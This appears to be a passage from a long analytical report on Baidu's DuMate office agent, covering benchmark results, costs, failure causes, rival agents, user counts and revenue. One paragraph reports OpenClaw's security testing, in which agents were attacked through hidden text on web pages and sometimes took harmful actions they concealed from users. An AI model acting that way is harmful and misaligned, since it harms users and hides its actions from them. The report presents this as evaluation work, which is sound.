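DuMate with Opus passed an average of 90.9% of the checks per task. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every check, so this figure is not the share of tasks completed. Niu and colleagues mention "substantial gaps in strict task completion" but publish no completion rates.

The missing completion rate could be almost anything between about half and nine-tenths. If each of the 200 tasks had six checks, DuMate would have failed about 109 of the 1,200 checks. If it failed only one check in each affected task, 109 tasks would be incomplete and the completion rate would be 45%. If it failed all six each time, about 18 tasks would be incomplete and the rate would be 91%. The actual rate is probably somewhere in between, because a missing file fails several checks at once, while a missing column may fail only one.

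The final score hides unfinished work in the same way. In the education example, the agent earned 0.80 although the workbook lacked a column the user had asked for. The score is the same whether the column would take two minutes to add or the workbook is useless without it.

Work can also pass every check and still be poor. A program can confirm that a sales report exists and has a section on Chengdu, but the Chengdu figure could be wrong. Gemini may catch such a mistake when it grades the report. To know how often DuMate's work is ready to send, a manager would also need the share of tasks that both pass every check and get high grades.

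### Time and tokens

DuMate's best score was also the slowest of all 20 combinations. These are the averages per task with Opus:

| Agent | Final score | Time in seconds | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 0.8548 | 1,039 | 1,562,000 |
| Hermes | 0.8181 | 517 | 771,000 |
| Claude Code | 0.8139 | 464 | 351,000 |
| OpenCode | 0.7982 | 604 | 776,000 |
| OpenClaw | 0.5821 | 300 | 817,000 |

DuMate scored 3.67 points higher than Hermes but took twice as long and used twice as many tokens. Twenty tasks in a row would take DuMate almost six hours and Hermes less than three. The extra time is worthwhile if it saves someone from fixing a report, but less so for a first draft that a person will rewrite anyway.

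A harness's time and token use depend on the model it runs, so the comparison changes with other models. With GPT-5.5, DuMate finished in half the time it needed with Opus but scored 4 points lower. With GLM, Claude Code used 4.6 million tokens per task, twice as many as DuMate, and scored much lower.

The paper gives no costs in money. Token totals are at best a rough guide to cost, because they include text stored from earlier calls, which the model's provider usually charges less for. The paper also doesn't estimate how long the tasks would take a person. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, a test of 100 office tasks, estimates that its tasks take a person 2.32 hours on average, so the agent's cost can be compared with the cost of a person's time.

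### Cluttered folders and other causes of failure

The largest difference between DuMate and its competitors appeared when Niu and colleagues filled the folders with distracting files. They added backups, old versions, duplicated text, conflicting values and damaged content. At the highest level, they made distracting versions of every file in the folder, up to ten files per task. All five agents used Opus.

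| Agent | Score with the original clutter | Score with the most clutter | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 0.8548 | 0.8381 | 1.67 |
| OpenCode | 0.7982 | 0.6937 | 10.45 |
| Claude Code | 0.8139 | 0.6286 | 18.53 |
| Hermes | 0.8181 | 0.6173 | 20.08 |
| OpenClaw | 0.5821 | 0.4872 | 9.49 |

DuMate's lead grew from less than 4 points to more than 14. This matters for ordinary office work, where a folder may well contain both `sales_final` and `sales_final2`. These distractors are meant to resemble files like the old Chengdu spreadsheet in the earlier example.

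The experiment does not show why DuMate did so well. DuMate selects context for each step, which may help it leave out irrelevant files. Baidu may also have developed the program on similar folders, since it sees real users' clutter every day. Tests with other base models, and with clutter designed by someone else, would show how far the advantage extends.

The researchers examined 50 incomplete runs by DuMate and 50 by Claude Code and assigned each a main cause of failure.

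| Main cause | DuMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped early or ran out of time | 14 | 16 |
| Wrong method or wrong use of a tool | 15 | 11 |
| Misread the request or used the wrong context | 7 | 18 |
| Missing software or a failing service | 12 | 3 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Claude Code's most common problem was losing track of the request or the relevant files, which fits its large loss in cluttered folders. DuMate more often failed to recover from problems in its environment. In one case, a user wanted a report on the power company Huaneng, with market data, news and investor sentiment. The web search returned an unreadable response, and the backup service could not find its server. DuMate tried other public sources, found nothing it could confirm, and delivered a report with the news and sentiment sections marked "unverifiable".

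DuMate's runs lasted about 25% longer than Claude Code's, averaged over the four models, so DuMate encountered more network faults. But the difference in length is too small to explain 12 failures against 3. These figures are shares of each agent's failures, however, and DuMate may have had fewer failures overall. If DuMate left 200 runs incomplete and Claude Code left 300, the table would imply 48 such failures for DuMate and 18 for Claude Code, a ratio of less than three to one.

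### Baidu's part in the test

The DuMateBench paper lists Baidu addresses for all three corresponding authors. It appeared on the same day Baidu launched its industry packages for DuMate, as Caixin reported, and the company presented the test as a public leaderboard. A high score for DuMate was therefore useful publicity.

Nothing suggests that the researchers falsified results, but their choices could still favour DuMate. People tend to give an agent the jobs it does well, so sessions from DuMate's users may underrepresent the jobs it does badly. The researchers also dropped sessions that made little use of tools or files, and DuMate may have given up in some of them. Baidu's engineers could have seen the original failures and fixed them before the researchers tested version 1.0.59. They also know how to set up their own program, while a rival may run badly because of a setting that its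 developers would have noticed. This could explain OpenClaw's result with Opus.

The paper has some protection against these problems. The agents received the same instructions and files, the judge came from Google, and the researchers published the code and data so that others can repeat the test. They also described DuMate's failures in detail. In the ethics section, they acknowledge that users of one platform may not represent all occupations or kinds of work, but they do not discuss Baidu's interest in the result.

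For a Chinese office deciding what to buy, a bigger limitation is that none of the other four agents is an office product from Tencent, Alibaba or ByteDance. Tencent has its own test, *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026), which covers programming, web, office and security tasks. The comparison would be more convincing if DuMate were tested on Tencent's tasks and WorkBuddy on Baidu's, preferably by a third party.

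### PinchBench

DuMate had already topped PinchBench, a test by an outside company, Kilo Code. Kilo Code sells a hosted version of OpenClaw and made the test to help its customers choose a base model. Its *Claw-some AI Agent Testing* explains that the test normally keeps OpenClaw as the harness and changes only the model. Most of the tasks are small and practical, such as creating a calendar entry, summarising a document or sorting emails by urgency.

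According to 青山, DuMate took the first two places on 8 May, with 93.3% and 93.2% over 147 tasks. The article gives scores of 89.0% for the same Anthropic model and 91.6% for the same OpenAI model outside DuMate, and concludes that DuMate's harness made the models more effective. These two scores are probably swapped, because *PinchBench · Kilo Code 出品的 OpenClaw Agent Benchmark*, a set of study notes that copied the leaderboard that month, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.7 at 91.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 89.0%. Either way, DuMate led by 1.6 to 4.3 points, similar to its leads on DuMateBench.

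Such small leads call for caution, because the same notes also list a lower, average score for each model, only 73.7% for Opus 4.7 and 75.5% for GPT-5.5. The higher figure is probably a model's best run and the lower one the average of all its runs. If so, a company can gain far more than 4 points by running the test ten times and submitting the best result. Kilo Code runs official tests on standard hardware but also accepts results from outsiders, which it marks as unofficial. 青山 does not report DuMate's average or whether its results were official.

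An earlier version of PinchBench was even easier to exploit. It had 23 tasks and ranked agents by their average on the tasks they completed, so an agent that completed one easy task perfectly could outrank one that averaged 94.8% on all 23. Kilo Code's *PinchBench 2.0 is here* describes how the company fixed this, expanded the test to 148 tasks and began to show how much results vary. It argues that a model that steadily scores 0.85 is more useful than one that averages 0.90 but varies widely. This is probably true for an office worker who hands over a task once and can't pick the best of several attempts.

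By 21 July, DuMate had lost the top place to a separate Baidu product, the task agent in the Wenxin assistant, which led the new version of the benchmark, PinchBench v2, with 94.6%, according to DoNews' *百度文心助手任务 Agent 登顶知名大模型榜单 PinchBench v2* (2026). The agent's average was 94.4%, so its runs were consistent. Baidu's AI search team published the test procedure, so others can check the result.

### When every product scores above 91

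凤凰网's *国产龙虾Claw大对决* (2026) reported on 7 August that the Wenxin assistant had also won the second round of XClaw, a comparison of ten Chinese office agents by the testing organisation SuperCLUE. It scored 97.62, followed by Xiaomi's MiMo Claw and Tencent's WorkBuddy, which were 0.13 points apart. The average score was 94.53 and the lowest was 91.31. The article does not list all ten products, so it is unclear whether DuMate was among them.

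In another outside test that month, a research centre under the industry ministry compared five agents on Word, PowerPoint and Excel work. Baidu's document service, Baidu Library, came first, according to Deep News' *National Industrial Information Security Center Releases Office Agent Report*. Baidu sells several office agents, and this result is evidence about DuMate only if DuMate and Baidu Library share a harness and a model.

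XClaw's total scores are close because most of the work was easy for every product. Nearly every product got almost full marks for writing and for remembering earlier conversation. If every agent can do the same 90 of a test's 100 tasks, the ranking depends on the other 10, and a single lucky answer can change it.

SuperCLUE ran each task three times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of luck, but a difference of 0.13 points is still too small to guide a choice. The difference between first and last place may matter more than it seems. The first product lost 2.38 points and the last lost 8.69, so if lost points correspond to mistakes, the last product makes more than three times as many as the first.

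The products differed much more in programming, where scores averaged 86.99 and ranged from 79.63 to 97.22, with MiMo Claw at the top. If the five areas of the test count equally, that 17.59-point gap adds only about 3.5 points to the difference in the totals. An office that needs an agent to clean data with small programs would learn more from the programming scores than from the overall ranking, while one that mainly wants help with emails could choose almost any of the ten.

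## Users, rivals and revenue after the launch

By August, when SuperCLUE was comparing ten Chinese office agents, interest in OpenClaw had fallen far below its March peak, but DuMate's monthly user count had risen more than tenfold in July. Measurement companies disagree about how many users DuMate had, and by the end of September the growth had added little to Baidu's revenue.

### How far interest in OpenClaw fell

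As people bought separate computers for their agents at the height of the craze, the online marketplace Tmall reported a 40% rise in computer sales in March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. One Beijing programmer's installation business grew to more than 100 employees and 7,000 orders within weeks. By April, at least 14 large Chinese internet, AI model and hardware companies had released lobster products or services, 凤凰网 reported.

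| Measure | At the peak | By late August |
|---|---|---|
| Active copies | 85,000 in China, 48,900 in the United States | More in the United States than in China |
| Visits | About 28.8 million | Under 10 million |
| New GitHub stars | About 5,900 a day | About 800 a week |
| Weekly downloads from NPM, a registry of programs for Node.js | More than 1.5 million | Back to the level before the craze |

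The last three rows are worldwide figures from 字母AI's *龙虾之父，困在了龙虾里*. Only the count of active copies separates China from other countries. Capelouto reports the reversal without new totals, so growth in the United States may account for part of it.

The drops in new stars and downloads also overstate the loss of users. People star a project only once, so new stars measure new attention, and the total was still rising, reaching 388,000 by the end of August. Existing users download the program again for each update, but OpenClaw's developers published no stable release for almost seven weeks before 31 August, which alone would have reduced downloads. The fall in visits is harder to explain away, because visits had already halved to 14.2 million in April, when updates were still frequent.

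### Why people stopped

Capelouto cites a Chinese technology outlet that blamed the difficult set-up and the cost of tokens. The Council on Foreign Relations says an agent can use five to thirty times as many tokens per task as a chat. Costs rose further on 4 April, when Anthropic stopped letting customers use their Claude subscriptions through OpenClaw, so they had to buy extra usage or pay by the token. Steinberger later said that tuning OpenClaw so closely to one company's models had been his own strategic mistake.

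That change probably mattered less in China, because DuClaw and its competitors ran on Chinese models, which can cost a fifth to a twentieth as much as American ones. Chinese companies had also reduced set-up to a few clicks by March and interest still fell, so set-up can't be the whole explanation either.

凤凰网 argues more convincingly that many people left because they had no regular job to give the agent. A chatbot is useful as soon as someone opens it, while OpenClaw users have to define tasks, manage permissions and make frequent repairs. The gateway could crash without restarting, and updates could disable a routine that had worked the day before. The security warnings gave people another reason to leave, although nobody has measured how many left because of them.

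Those who still wanted an agent had easier options. Nous Research released Hermes in late February with a built-in sandbox and an approval step for dangerous commands. By late August, it was gaining almost 9,000 GitHub stars a week, about eleven times as many as OpenClaw. The large Chinese companies offered ordinary office workers ready-made agents with simpler pricing and subsidies. 字母AI estimates that these can do 90% of what a general agent does. It gives no basis for the figure, but the tasks in DuMateBench are much the same as the ones users had tried to give their lobsters.

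### What the August release tried to mend

OpenClaw's developers called the 31 August version "OpenClaw 2.0". It had 933 contributors and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed code changes), about half of all the pull requests the project had ever accepted.

The new installer looks for the user's existing ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models, and leaves optional settings for later. A rewritten browser app opens on a conversation and shows the progress of each task. The agent can retrieve relevant material from earlier conversations and tidy its long-term memory while idle, so that users need to repeat less background information. Several people can share a task, with separate rights to read, suggest, draft or take part.

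Many of the security changes address warnings from the spring. The installer blocks any set-up that would expose the gateway to the internet without a login. Plug-ins with executable code require extra confirmation, and a one-time approval for an automated task lapses if the task changes.

The developers also published results from 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with Claude Opus 4.5 as the base model and 8.5% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user, so the rates leave out harm that the user noticed. Even a 0.5% success rate is a risk, because an attacker can place the same hidden text on thousands of web pages.

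字母AI's main criticism is that competing agents already had most of these features. The release makes OpenClaw easier to install and safer to run, but people who uninstalled it because they had no regular task for it have little new reason to return. Steinberger said on a podcast in August that the work had become dealing with bugs, security incidents and messages every day, and that he had begun to stop using OpenClaw.

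### DuMate's 6.74 million users

DuMate had 6.743 million monthly desktop users in July, up 1,063.79% from June, according to 齐鲁壹点's *AI办公桌面端月活超3000万，WorkBuddy与百度搭子包揽总榜前二* (2026). An increase of 1,063.79% means that July's figure was 11.64 times June's:

6.743 million ÷ 11.6379 ≈ 0.58 million

DuMate gained about 6.2 million users in a month, but its growth rate was high largely because it started with few users. Tencent's WorkBuddy had 11.15 million users in July, and DuMate had about 60% as many. Together they had about 60% of the market, which the same ranking put at roughly 30 million people.

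The ranking comes from the AI Product List, an outside organisation that tracks AI products. Other companies' counts look quite different:

| Month in 2026 | Who counted | WorkBuddy | DuMate | Alibaba's Qianwen Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | AI Product List, desktop only | 11.15 million | 6.74 million | Not given |
| July | Xsignal, worked back from its August growth rates | 6.58 million | 2.59 million | 0.31 million |
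| August | Xsignal | 11.37 million | 7.88 million | 1.22 million |
| September | QuestMobile, all devices | 32.35 million | 9.77 million | 7.91 million |
| October | QuestMobile, all devices | 36.67 million | Not given | 46.71 million |

The AI Product List's July figure for DuMate is 2.6 times Xsignal's, possibly because the two define "active" differently. A count could include everyone whose computer runs the program, even if it only starts with Windows, or only people who open its window or send it a request. The published rankings give no definition that would show which users each one counts.

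观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026) reports that DuMate's users grew 1,567.5% over the quarter, based on QuestMobile's September count. That implies about 0.59 million users in June, almost the same as the AI Product List's 0.58 million. DuMate was therefore probably small in June and had several million users by the end of the summer, whatever the exact total for July.

### How much people used it

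杜, 罗 and 任 (2026), in *AI应用月报*, a monthly survey that uses Xsignal's data, also report how often people used each program in August.

| Product | Minutes per user in the month | Uses per user in the month |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Coze | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| WorkBuddy | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| Qianwen Office | 9.1 | 5.2 |
| DuMate | 2.5 | 4.7 |

The average DuMate user spent two and a half minutes with it in the month, about 32 seconds at a time. Multiplying users by minutes per user gives about 20 million minutes for DuMate and 230 million for WorkBuddy. WorkBuddy therefore had nearly 12 times as much use, with 1.4 times as many users in this count.

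Time spent is an imperfect measure of how useful an agent is, because a user can request a report in 30 seconds and do something else while the agent writes it. But WorkBuddy's users can do the same, and they came back four times as often as DuMate's. Many of DuMate's users were new, though, and may have joined late in the month, which would have left them less time to return.

Baidu's own figures suggest much heavier use. Baidu found that 60% of tasks involve at least three steps and that 95% of users go on to download, edit, share or publish what DuMate produces, according to *AI办公，卡在哪了？* (陈, 2026). Both sets of figures could be true if a minority of users give DuMate most of its real work, while many others open it and leave without a finished file.

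This pattern would fit a promotion that brought in curious people, but there is no public breakdown of where the new users came from. Baidu also upgraded DuMate on 10 July, so the product had improved. 字母AI reported that the large companies were subsidising their office agents, but did not say how much Baidu spent.

Baidu's growth claims don't always match outside counts. At the launch in late August, Shen Dou said the number of users had grown almost ninefold over the past month. Growth of that size from July's 6.74 million would mean about 60 million users, six times QuestMobile's total for September. He was probably referring to the earlier jump or to a narrower group of users.

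### WorkBuddy, Qianwen Office and the autumn

Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which had rushed out lobsters in March, consolidated their agents that summer and put the resources into office software. On 20 July Tencent moved QClaw's business and part of its team into the department that runs WorkBuddy. Alibaba combined three agents into Qianwen Office on 3 August. The next day, news emerged that Baidu was moving staff from dodo, an internal office agent, to DuMate.

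*AI 办公混战，腾讯百度抢先* (山上, 2026) repeats an account that a few Tencent product managers built the first version of WorkBuddy in a weekend as a side project, using the company's programming agent, CodeBuddy. WorkBuddy became popular with non-technical staff, and Tencent opened it to the public during the OpenClaw craze.

WorkBuddy's main advantage is WeCom, Tencent's workplace chat app, which more than 14 million organisations use. In October Tencent put WorkBuddy into WeCom's staff directory, so employees could give it work the way they message a colleague. DoNews' *AI办公三强争霸* compares this with the selling points of DuMate, which can operate old company software that has no connection for outside programs and can be installed on a company's own servers. Those features matter to a bank or a factory, but an office that already uses WeCom can try WorkBuddy without adopting another program.

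The latest count, published on 1 December, changed the order again. 界面's *QuestMobile：AI办公月活规模近2亿，千问办公多端月活第一* (2026) put Qianwen Office first in October with 46.7 million users, nearly six times its September figure. The increase may partly reflect a change in which Alibaba products QuestMobile includes. ByteDance's Doubao Work had 19.3 million users, and the whole category had 193 million, up 84.4% since July. The article does not name DuMate, whose latest published figure is 9.77 million, for September.

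### Counting agents instead of users

In May, before these rankings, Robin Li had suggested counting daily active agents (DAA) rather than the daily active users that internet companies usually report. TechNode reported his argument that tokens measure input rather than output, so they show what AI costs but not what it achieves. He predicted that the world could one day have more than 10 billion daily active agents.

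The argument for counting agents instead of users is that the amount of work done no longer rises with the number of users. A sales manager who has one agent checking prices overnight, another combining branch reports and a third preparing slides might look at the screen for only two minutes. This would count as one user but three agents. Counting agents would also stop rewarding software for holding people's attention when it is meant to save them time.

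But an active agent may not finish anything useful. In one DuMateBench task, DuMate spent half an hour on a presentation and never exported it, yet it was active by Li's measure. A company could also raise its total by splitting one job among ten agents, or by having an agent run every hour to check an empty inbox. Running more agents is another form of input, so Li's objection to tokens also applies to his own measure. He did describe the agents that matter as those that complete tasks and deliver results, but counting them requires a rule for when a task is complete and someone other than the agent to apply it.

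Baidu has published such figures for its own staff in *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), a feature it sponsored on 财新网. Over a year, its daily active agents rose from 5,000 to 37,000, and the "effective tasks" they completed each week rose from about 84,000 to more than a million. Tasks per agent therefore rose from about 17 a week to at least 27. The task count is more informative than the agent count, although the article doesn't define "effective".

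The same article reports that Baidu's department for digital presenters completed 564 rounds of product development in the third quarter and cut its delivery time by 28.8%. Customers might pay for faster delivery, which makes it a useful measure of results, although other changes could have contributed to the cut.

### Industry packages and paying companies

Baidu turned to paying customers on 27 August, when it released 15 industry packages for DuMate. Caixin described the target as a largely untapped market of more than 120 million white-collar workers. Companies are attractive because they may pay for things that individuals rarely need, such as audit records, central control of permissions and installation on their own servers.

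At another event on 21 October, Baidu said that DuMate's business customers had increased by 83% in a month and its professional users ninefold, DoNews reported. Without starting figures, these growth rates don't show how many customers or users DuMate has.

One of the customers, a small maker of fitted furniture called Airuika (艾瑞卡), uses DuMate to keep track of enquiries and orders. Its videos were bringing in 300 to 400 enquiries a month, which sales staff had been typing into spreadsheets. Zhang Jinghan, who had taken over the family business a year earlier, used DuMate with the Miaoda skill to build a customer database and a page where buyers can follow their orders. Staff now forward chat records to a bot, and DuMate extracts what the customer wants and the next step. Zhang's mother, who had made custom furniture for more than 20 years, first called a new system a waste but later began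 using it herself.

The bot runs in Tencent's WeCom app, so even a customer Baidu chose to present uses Tencent's software to send work to DuMate. The account includes no figures for time saved or extra sales.

It is unclear what companies typically pay for DuMate. Customers are becoming more careful about AI's running costs. The 财新网 feature cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in which 80% thought AI had made them more productive, but only 37% saw a benefit to their organisation's operating profit. About a fifth said their organisation limited its use of AI because of running costs. An agent that uses over a million tokens on one office task has to save a lot of work to satisfy such customers.

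### What the agents earn and cost

Baidu does not report revenue separately for DuMate or its other agents. It lists DuMate under AI Applications, which also includes its document service, Baidu Wenku, and its online storage, Baidu Drive. The figures for the first two quarters come from the results that Baidu (2026) published on 18 August, and those for the third quarter come from 中国商报's *百度核心AI新业务收入占比连续3个季度过半* (2026).

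| Revenue in billions of yuan | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Applications | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| AI cloud infrastructure | 8.8 | 7.3 | 8.2 |
| Online advertising | 12.6 | 13.1 | 11.9 |

DuMate's user count multiplied in the third quarter, but revenue from AI Applications, at about 2.5 billion yuan, was only 1% (about 25 million yuan) higher than in the second quarter and flat on the year before. If all of that increase had come from DuMate, each of its average of 8 million monthly users would have brought in about 1 yuan a month. DuMate may have earned more if falling sales of older products offset some of its revenue, but most of its new users were probably paying nothing.

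According to the summary in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), Baidu's third-quarter announcement described what DuMate could do but gave no revenue or user figure for it. Baidu said it had opened DuMate's harness to partners, who use it in a series of products called Mate+. This could bring in revenue from other companies' customers. The announcement did give a monthly user figure for Baidu's main app, 604 million, down from 708 million a year earlier.

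The growth in Baidu's AI business came from renting out computing power. Cloud infrastructure revenue rose by 4 billion yuan from a year earlier, while total AI revenue rose by only 3.6 billion, according to 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). Some of that computing power presumably runs other companies' agents, so Baidu can profit from agents even when customers choose a competitor's.

The costs of the agents are just as hard to isolate. 凤凰网 reported that Baidu's operating profit, excluding its video service iQIYI and items such as share-based pay, fell 56% from the second quarter, to 1.69 billion yuan. Baidu attributed its higher cost of revenue mainly to the cloud and to payments for web traffic. Selling and administrative costs, which may include promotion for DuMate, rose from 3.9 billion to 4.7 billion yuan. If Baidu had spent 10 yuan to attract each of the roughly 9.2 million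 users that DuMate gained between June and September, it would have spent 92 million yuan, or about 12% of that increase.

Baidu also has to pay for the computing behind each free task. It can recover that cost if enough users move to paid plans or companies buy the enterprise edition, but it has not published the share of users who pay or the average cost of a task. On 17 November, the day after the results, its shares closed in Hong Kong at HK$70.90, their lowest close in five years. Baidu's latest published accounts cover the third quarter, so they do not include the customers it reported gaining in October.
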